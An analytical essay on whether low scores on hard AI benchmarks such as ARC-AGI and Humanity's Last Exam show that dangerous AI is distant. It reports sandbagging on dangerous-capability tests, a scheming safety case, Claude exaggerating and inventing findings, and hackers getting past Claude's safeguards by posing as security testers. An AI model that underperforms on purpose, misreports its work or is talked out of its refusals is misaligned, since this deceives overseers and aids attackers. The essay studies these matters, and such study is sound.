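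Filtering also changes what a test covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* points out that filtering can eliminate coverage of skills a task requires if the filtering model already has them. The remaining questions test that model's weaknesses, so a score on them is a poor guide to its overall ability.

ARC-AGI-2 is less exposed to some of this because its makers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. Its low scores in 2025 reflected a real difference between models and people, as Bouchard insisted to calebp. But the makers had looked for such a difference, and in 2025 they could expect to find one whether dangerous AI was three or thirty years away.

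### When a test survives

A test that stays unsolved long after launch is better evidence than a new one, because developers have had time to work on it. Suppose the chance that a test stays unsolved for 18 months is 0.1 if danger is near and 0.5 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so a test that stays unsolved lowers a 30% probability that danger is near to 8%. If AI solves the test within the 18 months, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and the probability rises from 30% to 44%. Anyone who would be reassured by the test staying unsolved should commit in advance to raising their estimate to 44% if it is solved.

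A benchmark's survival is weak evidence if nobody is trying hard to solve it. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described ARC-AGI-1 as five years old and still unbeaten on 5 December 2024. Yet the top score on its hidden tasks had risen from 33% to 55.5% that year, after the launch of a global competition. Later that month OpenAI reached 88% on a new set of tasks of the same kind, using enormous computing power. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's result would have been about 53%, "impressive but not revolutionary", on a budget like that of earlier entrants. The test's long survival may therefore partly reflect how little computing power anyone had used on it. With so little effort, survival is likely whether or not danger is near, so the likelihood ratio moves back towards 1.

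Anyone arguing from an unsolved benchmark also has to choose which one to cite. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks by December 2026, so the argument now needs a different benchmark. There will nearly always be one available. The ARC-AGI series has gone through three versions, and work on Humanity's Last Exam began because models had mastered MMLU.

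An unsolved benchmark is weaker evidence if it was chosen after the results were known. Suppose there are five tests, each only weakly related to danger, with a 0.5 chance of being solved if danger is near and 0.4 if it isn't. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one test remains unsolved is 97% if danger is near and 99% if it isn't. Citing an unsolved test afterwards therefore lowers a 30% estimate that danger is near by less than half a percentage point. Someone who had named one test in advance and found it unsolved could have lowered the estimate to 26%.

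Choosing a test after seeing which ones remain unsolved does much less harm when passing every test is a necessary condition for danger. Suppose there are five independent tests, each with a 0.98 chance of being solved if danger is near and a 0.80 chance if it is not. The chance that at least one remains unsolved is then about 10% if danger is near and 67% if not, so finding an unsolved test still lowers a 30% probability of near-term danger to about 6%. Sceptics can therefore legitimately move from one test to the next, as long as they can show that a dangerous system would have to pass each of them. They can't show this merely by pointing out that AI systems fail the new test.

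### Floors and ceilings

Even a fair and well-chosen test measures ability poorly when nearly every answer is wrong. Psychologists study this problem with item response theory, a set of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, apply a simple version to language models. The probability P of a correct answer is

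P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. The amount that one answer reveals about ability, called Fisher information, is a² × P × (1 − P).

At P = 0.5, the product P(1 − P) is 0.25. At P = 0.01 or P = 0.99, it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. When a model is almost certain to get a question right or almost certain to get it wrong, seeing the expected result reveals hardly anything about its ability. For questions of equal difficulty, 120 tasks on which a model scores 1% locate its ability about as precisely as five tasks on which it scores 50%. Sharper questions help. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that doubling a question's sharpness quadruples its information. But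 the questions would have to be five times as sharp to make up for a score of 1% instead of 50%.

Balkır and colleagues give each model the questions closest to its level and skip those it would almost certainly pass or fail. With 2% of a full evaluation's budget, they produced a ranking of models that agreed fairly well with the full one. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found a similar loss of information in results from real language-model benchmarks. The estimated information fell almost to zero for a large share of questions, and the problem was worst for the weakest and strongest models. Some of that loss came from treating each question's difficulty as exactly known, and allowing for uncertainty largely avoided it.

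Large improvements can also be invisible when scores are near zero. In the simple model, the gain in ability that raises a score from 0.1% to 1% would raise a score of 50% to 91%. On a set of 120 tasks, going from 0.1% to 1% means solving an average of about 1.2 tasks instead of about 0.1, a difference that could easily be mistaken for luck. A score that stays near zero is therefore compatible with either no progress or a lot of it.

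The early ARC-AGI-2 results show this floor effect. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues published scores on both versions of the test. Icecuber, the brute-force program that won the 2020 contest, scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3, on its medium setting, scored 53% and 3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 beat Icecuber on the first version but lost to it on the second. Chollet and colleagues wrote that scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 generally aren't meaningful, because they probably come from noise or lucky pattern matches.

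This weakens both sides of the argument between Bouchard and Ben West. West counted the rise from 0.8% to 4% as about two doublings in a year, while Bouchard saw mostly a flat line. On 120 tasks, those scores equal about one and five solved tasks, both below the level that the test's makers considered meaningful. Phan and colleagues give a similar warning about Humanity's Last Exam. Models scored above zero on it partly because their answers vary between attempts, so a model sometimes guesses correctly on a question it failed when the questions were being selected. They write that small changes close to zero are "not strongly indicative of progress".

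A benchmark is saturated when the same loss of information occurs at the top of the scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) notes that benchmarks can also saturate below full marks, and cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 of them highly or very highly saturated.

Scores of 1% and 99% are equally imprecise measurements of ability. A score near zero shows only that a model's ability is well below the test's difficulty, and a score near the top shows only that it is well above. The low score is useful if AI becomes dangerous only at a level far above the test, because the model must then be below that level. But if AI becomes dangerous at a level far below the test, a model that scores 1% may or may not be dangerous already.

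### What a clean result can prove

Red-team testers, who give a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, face a related problem when they find none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testers can conclude from such a result. The reasoning also applies to unsolved benchmarks, but the figures do not, because they concern harmful answers rather than a lack of correct ones.

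Kaur's name for the most that any single result could shift a person's odds, within a fixed testing budget, is the evidential ceiling. For a clean sheet on n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − u) ÷ (1 − s)]ⁿ,

where u is the rate of harmful answers from a model with elevated risk and s is the rate from an acceptably safe one. Suppose that u is 0.1% and s is 0.05%. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, the ratio is 0.77. If a tester began with a 30% probability that the model was the riskier kind, a clean sheet would lower it only to 25%. Both kinds of model would usually get through 520 prompts without a single harmful answer.

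When harms are more common, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, a run with no harmful answers on the same 520 prompts carries 3.78 bits of evidence for the safer model (each bit is a factor of two in the odds). That would lower a 30% probability that the model is the riskier one to 3%. Kaur compares this with a run that contains exactly one harmful answer, which still carries 2.77 bits in favour of the safer model, because the riskier one would give about five harmful answers on average. The absence of something can therefore be strong evidence if we would have expected to see it. Likewise, an unsolved benchmark is strong evidence against danger only if a world close to danger would very probably have produced a solution.

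Kaur extends the formula to any method of testing by replacing the two harm rates with the method's success rates against a risky model and a safe one. If the method succeeds 90% of the time against both, a single failure is no evidence either way. The gap between the two rates is what matters. To estimate the rate for risky models, Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a model already known to have the capability in question. A laboratory can build such a model and run its tests on it, but nobody can observe a set of worlds in which dangerous AI was three years away and measure how often a given benchmark was unsolved in them. The 0.98 for a necessary-condition test therefore has to come from an argument about what dangerous systems need.

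The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but Kaur notes that real tests often contain families of similar prompts, so they have fewer separate trials than it seems. Hard benchmarks can have the same problem. If one missing skill or one unhelpful harness setting causes a model to fail all 120 puzzles, the failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 120.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers weighed poor test results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind had argued that its models were unable to scheme, or secretly pursue aims of their own, partly because they did poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers asked whether the tests captured the right abilities, whether the models really did badly on them, and whether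 that would still be true once the models were in use. On situational awareness, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the particular behaviours tested. They considered publishing likelihood ratios but gave no exact figures in the main text, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

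## How long have hard benchmarks stayed unsolved?

Step 4 of the argument is that a low score implies slow progress. People could have drawn that inference from ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025 and from ARC-AGI-3 a year later, and both tests now have enough dated results to check it. The table lists the best published scores on both tests and on Humanity's Last Exam. Where a row has two scores, they come from different harnesses.

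| Benchmark | Date | Best score | System and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | 3% | OpenAI's o3, medium setting |
| | December 2025 | 54% | Google's Gemini 3 Pro with added software |
| | July 2026 | 90.4% | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | Best model at launch |
| | July 2026 | 7.8%, then 30.2% | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Opus 5 |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% / 99.9% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard harness / with the provider's memory features |
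| | December 2026 | 81.2% / 100% | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness / OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with the provider's memory features |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | About 10% or lower | Leading models at launch |
| | October 2026 | About 61% | Best model, without tools |

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, and the top score took 16 months to reach 90%. ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026. Its top score reached 99.9% in a little over five months with one harness, but was still below 90% after eight months with the other. Humanity's Last Exam has stayed unsolved for longer than either, at about 21 months, although its best score has risen by about 50 percentage points.

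### From 3% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 scores look flat and then jump, a pattern Bouchard and Colbourn argued about in 2025, but steady improvement can produce that shape. o3 scored 3% in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for 24 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model without added software, scored 37.6% in early December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), almost exactly halfway between those dates.

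The simple item response model converts these scores into ability. With question sharpness set to 1, a score of 3% corresponds to an ability 3.5 units below the difficulty of the tasks, 37.6% to 0.5 units below, and 90.4% to 2.2 units above. Ability therefore rose by 3.0 units in the first seven and a half months and by 2.7 in the next seven and a half, a nearly constant pace.

At the same pace, the score seven and a half months before April 2025 would have been about 0.2%. Someone watching the leaderboard during that period would have seen a rise of less than three percentage points and might reasonably have called it stagnation. A low score is therefore a poor guide to the speed of progress. The calculation is rough, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the test's makers consider a score as low as 3% to be within the range of noise.

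Even the level of performance was hard to pin down in December 2025, because three scores were current. The winner of that year's contest, which limited the hardware entrants could use, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A company called Poetiq scored 54% at about $30 per task by running Gemini 3 Pro inside what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. The loop has the model propose many candidate solutions, checks them, feeds the results back and repeats until an answer works. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task.

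ARC Prize concluded that engineering was now the main obstacle to a high score on the first two ARC-AGI formats, while solving them efficiently still needed new science. Its forecast about accuracy held up. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. The winning systems run offline, and their code is public. Freely available systems reached roughly the level of July's best commercial model within five months, though on a different set of hidden tasks.

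In one highly ranked entry that Frieder describes, several copies of a model worked in separate workspaces, each writing and testing programs to transform the grids. A further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto four modest graphics processors, the system removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together rather than to a single breakthrough.

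Much more effort also went into the 2026 contests. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The two 2026 contests, one for each of the newer tests, drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries between them. Some of the speed therefore reflects the number of people trying, which a forecast based on scores alone would also have left out.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3

Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the test's creators took this as a measure of how far AI remained from human adaptability. On 1 May 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published an analysis of 160 game runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributes both models' scores of under 1% to those errors.

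GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model, scored 7.8% on the hidden games, though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture and finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI examined its attempts at the puzzle games and found that, much like GPT-5.5, it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They traced much of the trouble to the official harness.

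A reasoning model writes out its private reasoning before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still read a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to interpret the game again every turn. The harness also limited the record to 175,000 characters. Once a game passed that limit, the harness dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early observations of how the game worked.

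ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can learn from experience, so losing memory especially hurts performance. A person would also look slow to learn if they had to replan from scratch before every key press, with only some notes and a shrinking list of past presses.

OpenAI switched to two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarized old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the official game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

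With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Changing the settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's leaderboard score of 30.2%, which came from the hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol did considerably better on the public games even with an unchanged harness, so the two figures don't establish which model was stronger.

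OpenAI had a commercial interest in the finding and ran the new test itself. But its explanation was specific enough for others to check, and it did not rule out real weaknesses in the model, which still scored below the estimated human average after its memory was restored. The Foundation's list of reasoning errors and OpenAI's account of the harness can both be partly right, since a model that loses its plans will make more of these errors.

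### The case for a plain harness

Chollet mostly accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings that were available to any customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

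The Foundation had a good reason for keeping its harness plain. A plain harness makes a model's own shortcomings easier to see. If every developer uses its own software, a high score might come from the model or from the programming around it, and nobody can compare two models directly. An elaborate harness can even supply the skill that the test is supposed to measure. For example, a programmer who has played the games could write software that keeps a map, or that tries each key once and records the effect, leaving the model less to work out.

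But a supposedly neutral harness also favours some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so deleting it tests them under conditions unlike their training and normal use. People also disagreed about whether the Foundation had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Anthropic's. If it had, OpenAI's models were at a disadvantage.

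The plain harness is better for ranking models under common conditions, but a harness with the provider's own memory features is better for finding out what a model can do in actual use, which is what matters in judging whether AI might be dangerous. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results, while maintaining that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the plain conditions.

### GPT-6 Astra and the December results

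GPT-6 Astra's results, published on 3 September 2026, separate the effect of a better model from that of a better harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Most of that gain must come from the model or the amount of computing it used. Adding OpenAI's memory features raised the score to 99.9%.

ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning it does before it answers. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. Extra reasoning had only partly made up for the lost memory. The best run with the memory features also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

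The efficiency results surprised the test's makers, who had expected before the launch that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would need many more moves than people. At maximum effort and with the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation found that the models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person.

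This helps explain how scores could rise so fast. If a model needs to grasp a game's rules before it can score well, a modest improvement in its ability to infer rules can turn many failures into near-perfect results and sharply raise its average across games. The scoring rule adds to the effect because it gives almost no credit for partial understanding.

On 4 December the Foundation announced its results for the year. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider's memory features and 70.3% without them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the standard harness, 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore solved under the conditions closest to commercial use, but not yet on the standard harness.

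Prizes for research papers also went to work on memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place with a system that gives the model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets it search that record with code. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 has each agent save confirmed rules, excluded rules and reusable programs to files that remain when the model's working memory fills up. The system doesn't train any model on the test games, so everything it learns during a game is in the text the model reads and the files it writes.

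### A score is a lower bound

A test records what a system did under certain conditions. Unless the result came from luck or answers learned in advance, the system's ability on those tasks is at least as high as its score, and may be much higher. The next table shows how much the same model's score has varied when testers changed the software around it.

| Model and test | Plainer set-up | Fuller set-up |
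|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% |

Elicitation is researchers' term for drawing out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation usually goes unnoticed because it looks like inability. In early July 2026, no one could tell from the 7.8% score alone that two settings were partly responsible for it. To find that out, someone had to be surprised by the result, read through the model's attempts and run the test again.

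Time and money also limit scores. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, missing answers count as wrong. This made o3's highest setting hard to judge in 2025, when it timed out on most ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The leaderboard's chart also leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run, which would exclude every GPT-6 Astra run described above. The testers had only a short time with Claude Opus 5, so they ran it on ARC-AGI-3 at its second-highest effort level.

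Refusals can also lower a score, especially on tests of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A low score for Fable on a hacking test could mean that the safeguards worked, and it would be weak evidence of what someone could do with Mythos or with a stolen copy of the model.

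A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have little reason to do so on puzzle games but more on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could lead the developer to restrict or retrain it. A model whose aims conflicted with those changes would benefit from failing. A low score from sandbagging could be the most misleading kind, because the model would have to be capable enough to recognise the test and act on what was at stake.

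Finally, a public leaderboard shows only the models that companies have let others test. Developers train and use new models internally before releasing them, so the best existing system is usually somewhat ahead of the best one listed. This lag matters for judging whether any existing AI is close to dangerous, though not for choosing a product.

These cases show that the gap between a model's score and its ability can't be predicted without further testing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and better software might have raised that to 1% or to 10%. A low score alone is not enough reason to assume great hidden ability. It deserves much more weight after a serious attempt to get the model's best performance than when it is the first score on a leaderboard.

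### Why fast solutions can mislead in the other direction

The lower bound applies only to the tasks in the test. ARC-AGI provides some of the best evidence for sceptics who doubt that the ability extends to other tasks. In 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, more than twice o3's ARC-AGI-2 score in April. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A year earlier, the best commercial model without added software had scored about the same on another set of tasks.

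These tiny systems can't write an essay or operate a computer. They do well because they specialise in coloured grids, and the Tiny Recursive Model does most of the relevant learning on the puzzles themselves. A rising ARC-AGI-2 score can therefore reflect progress on that benchmark alone. Poetiq's refinement loop raised similar doubts. ARC Prize described the refinement harnesses of the time as domain-specific, although it expected more general versions to appear in commercial models.

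There were also signs that large models had absorbed a lot of ARC material in training. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the Foundation found the number 3 described as green and 6 as magenta in the model's reasoning. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt presented only grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The hidden tasks were still secret, but they resemble the public ones closely enough for training on public data to help. The Foundation believed this was happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It couldn't tell whether developers had done it deliberately or how much it had raised the scores.

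These doubts apply less to ARC-AGI-3. Its hidden games have different rules from the public ones, and the memory features that raised the scores so much are general tools that companies already include in products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex. A gain from letting a model remember its own plans should therefore carry over to ordinary work better than a gain from software that checks grid puzzles. Still, unlike most jobs, ARC-AGI-3's games have definite endings and unchanging rules.

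Other tests remain further from being solved, including some that more closely resemble real work. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, sets demanding programming tasks and judges the results by the standards of production software. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the original version of FrontierCode and 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of real software tasks. The SWE-Bench Pro score alone would have made the model seem far closer to handling such work without help.

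Cognition released a harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in its comparison. The two versions have different tasks, so the rise from 29.3% to 49.1% doesn't measure progress. The second version is also too new to count as resistant. The original gives a better idea of the pace, because two Anthropic models were tested on it at about the same time, and the newer one, Fable 5, scored more than double the 13.4% of Claude Opus 4.8.

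AI research provides another example. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Automating AI research bears more directly on dangerous AI than solving ARC-AGI's coloured grids does, so a low score on InnovationEval is more interesting, regardless of ARC-AGI's history. But the result only describes the models of 2026 and doesn't show when AI might automate AI R&D.

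### The next test, and the time that safety work takes

With ARC-AGI-2 solved, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The organisers say the AI systems of 2026 can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In September the Foundation was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

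A low score on ARC-AGI-4 at launch won't show how long the benchmark will stay unsolved, though people would be tempted to repeat the argument from 2025. The score's meaning will depend partly on how well people do on the same tasks. If ordinary testers can do every task, as in the earlier versions, a low score will again show a gap between AI and people. If the tasks require ideas that few people would have, the test will be closer to Humanity's Last Exam, and an AI could fail it and still be better than most people at most things.

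Past benchmarks are only a rough guide to how long current ones will last. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, went unsolved for about five years. MMLU was released in September 2020, and Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, a little over three years later. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, lasted only about a year before models passed its human baseline, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, lasted less than two. Sixteen months for ARC-AGI-2 is therefore not unusual, but five months for ARC-AGI-3 is shorter than any of these. Benchmark lifetimes haven't shrunk steadily, and there are too few examples to establish a trend.

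Averaging the lifetimes of solved benchmarks tends to make benchmarks look more short-lived than they are, because it leaves out those that are still unsolved, whose full lifetimes aren't yet known. Statisticians call this problem censoring. It also occurs in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. The analysis of 60 benchmarks cited by Ulurmak and Kurban partly avoids it by including both solved and unsolved benchmarks, and just over half were not yet highly saturated. But the analysis counts benchmarks at one moment, so it doesn't show how long any of them had lasted or will last.

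It is reasonable to expect a new, prominent test on which AI scores near zero to stay unsolved for between several months and several years. A low score alone can't show which end of that range is more likely, so step 4 fails in its strong form. The range is also short compared with much of the work someone might choose instead of urgent safety measures. A doctorate, for example, usually takes three to six years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply later.

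Suppose a foundation had read the 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025 as a sign that there was plenty of time, and had moved its money from monitoring AI agents to five-year doctoral fellowships. AI systems would have solved the test before the first students finished their second year. The fellowships might still have been a good use of money, because solving a puzzle test doesn't mean that catastrophe is close. But the foundation's original reason for choosing them would no longer have held, with more than three years of the commitment left.

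A plan to wait until scores begin to rise could also leave too little time to act. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and early September 2026. In that time, a company could have set up additional monitoring if it already had the staff and software, but a legislature probably could not have drafted, debated and passed a law.

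## Have AI systems been dangerous while failing hard benchmarks?

Step 5 of the argument is that only AGI, or something near it, is gravely dangerous. If that is true, AI systems that fail ARC-AGI or Humanity's Last Exam shouldn't be doing serious harm or giving their developers good reason to expect it. The table lists incidents and safety decisions since 2025 alongside the benchmark scores of the models involved, or the nearest available figure.

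| Date | What the system did or might be able to do | Who established it | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help people build weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic, as a precaution | Best on ARC-AGI-2 a month earlier: 3% |
| September 2025 | Claude did most of the work in a spying campaign | Anthropic | Best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 by early December: 37.6% |
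| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws | Anthropic; software maintainers fixed some of them | 56.8% on HLE |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna needed safeguards in biology and hacking | OpenAI | 7.8%, 0.8% and 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators | Main model: unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a small part: 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 |
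| July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms | Anthropic | 56.8% on HLE |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking | OpenAI | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| December 2026 | Unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unknown |

A single dangerous model that fails a test refutes the claim that dangerous models always pass it, however many harmless models also fail. But in several of these cases, the evidence either that the model was dangerous or that it failed is weaker than it looks.

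### Help with weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains the decision. Its policy ties safeguards to how much a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The higher standard applies when a model reaches a set threshold, or when Anthropic can't establish that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the extra protections, but it had not yet settled the question for Opus 4, so it added them.

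Other AI systems now monitored users' requests and Opus 4's answers, and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's secure computers.

Opus 4 cannot have been close to solving either kind of hard benchmark. OpenAI's o3 had set the best published ARC-AGI-2 score, 3%, a month earlier. The HLE record was still 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

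The evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous is much weaker. Anthropic couldn't yet rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon, but it hadn't found that it could, and it said it might remove the protections if further tests were reassuring. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

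When the risk is uncertain, Anthropic's policy keeps stronger protection in place, whereas the argument from low scores would relax it. Under the policy, only evidence about weapons can justify lighter protection, so poor results on coloured-grid puzzles don't count. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to prefer this approach. They describe AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A low HLE score is also weak evidence about weapons capability, because the exam leaves out questions about weapons.

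The GPT-5.6 models allow a closer comparison because OpenAI published a safety judgement and benchmark scores for each of them on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company was treating Sol, Terra and Luna as having High capability in hacking and in biological and chemical risk. High is the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, and reaching it triggers special safeguards. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives their ARC-AGI-3 scores as 7.78%, 0.8% and 0.18% respectively. Luna, the smallest of the three, scored close to zero on the benchmark's games but still needed safeguards against helping with weapons.

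The standard harness understated what the models could do, but even with its memory restored, Sol still scored below the estimated human average. ARC Prize's *Results* shows Sol at 92.5% on the older test, ARC-AGI-2, so anyone still relying on that test would have counted Sol as passing. A version of Luna released three weeks later scored 59.6%, about the same as an average person.

OpenAI also judged that none of the three models reached its higher threshold, Critical. It thought they could support legitimate biological research but could not give someone enough help to create a highly dangerous new pathogen or toxin. The High rating is good evidence that a model can need urgent safeguards while failing ARC-AGI-3, but not that such a model could cause a catastrophe.

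### Spying and software flaws

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. They got past Claude's training against harmful behaviour by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

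Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack and what to steal. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting information from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic didn't name the version of Claude the hackers used, so its exact scores are unknown. But no commercial model at the time had come near solving ARC-AGI-2 or HLE, so it must have been failing both. The campaign therefore shows that people can do real harm with a model that fails hard benchmarks.

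It is less clear how much of the harm was due to the model. The hackers were skilled and well funded, and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The 80 to 90% estimate also comes only from Anthropic. Still, the company thought less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale.

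Seven months later Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic concluded that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It gave more than 50 organisations that build or protect important software access to the model, so that they could fix problems before attackers had similar tools.

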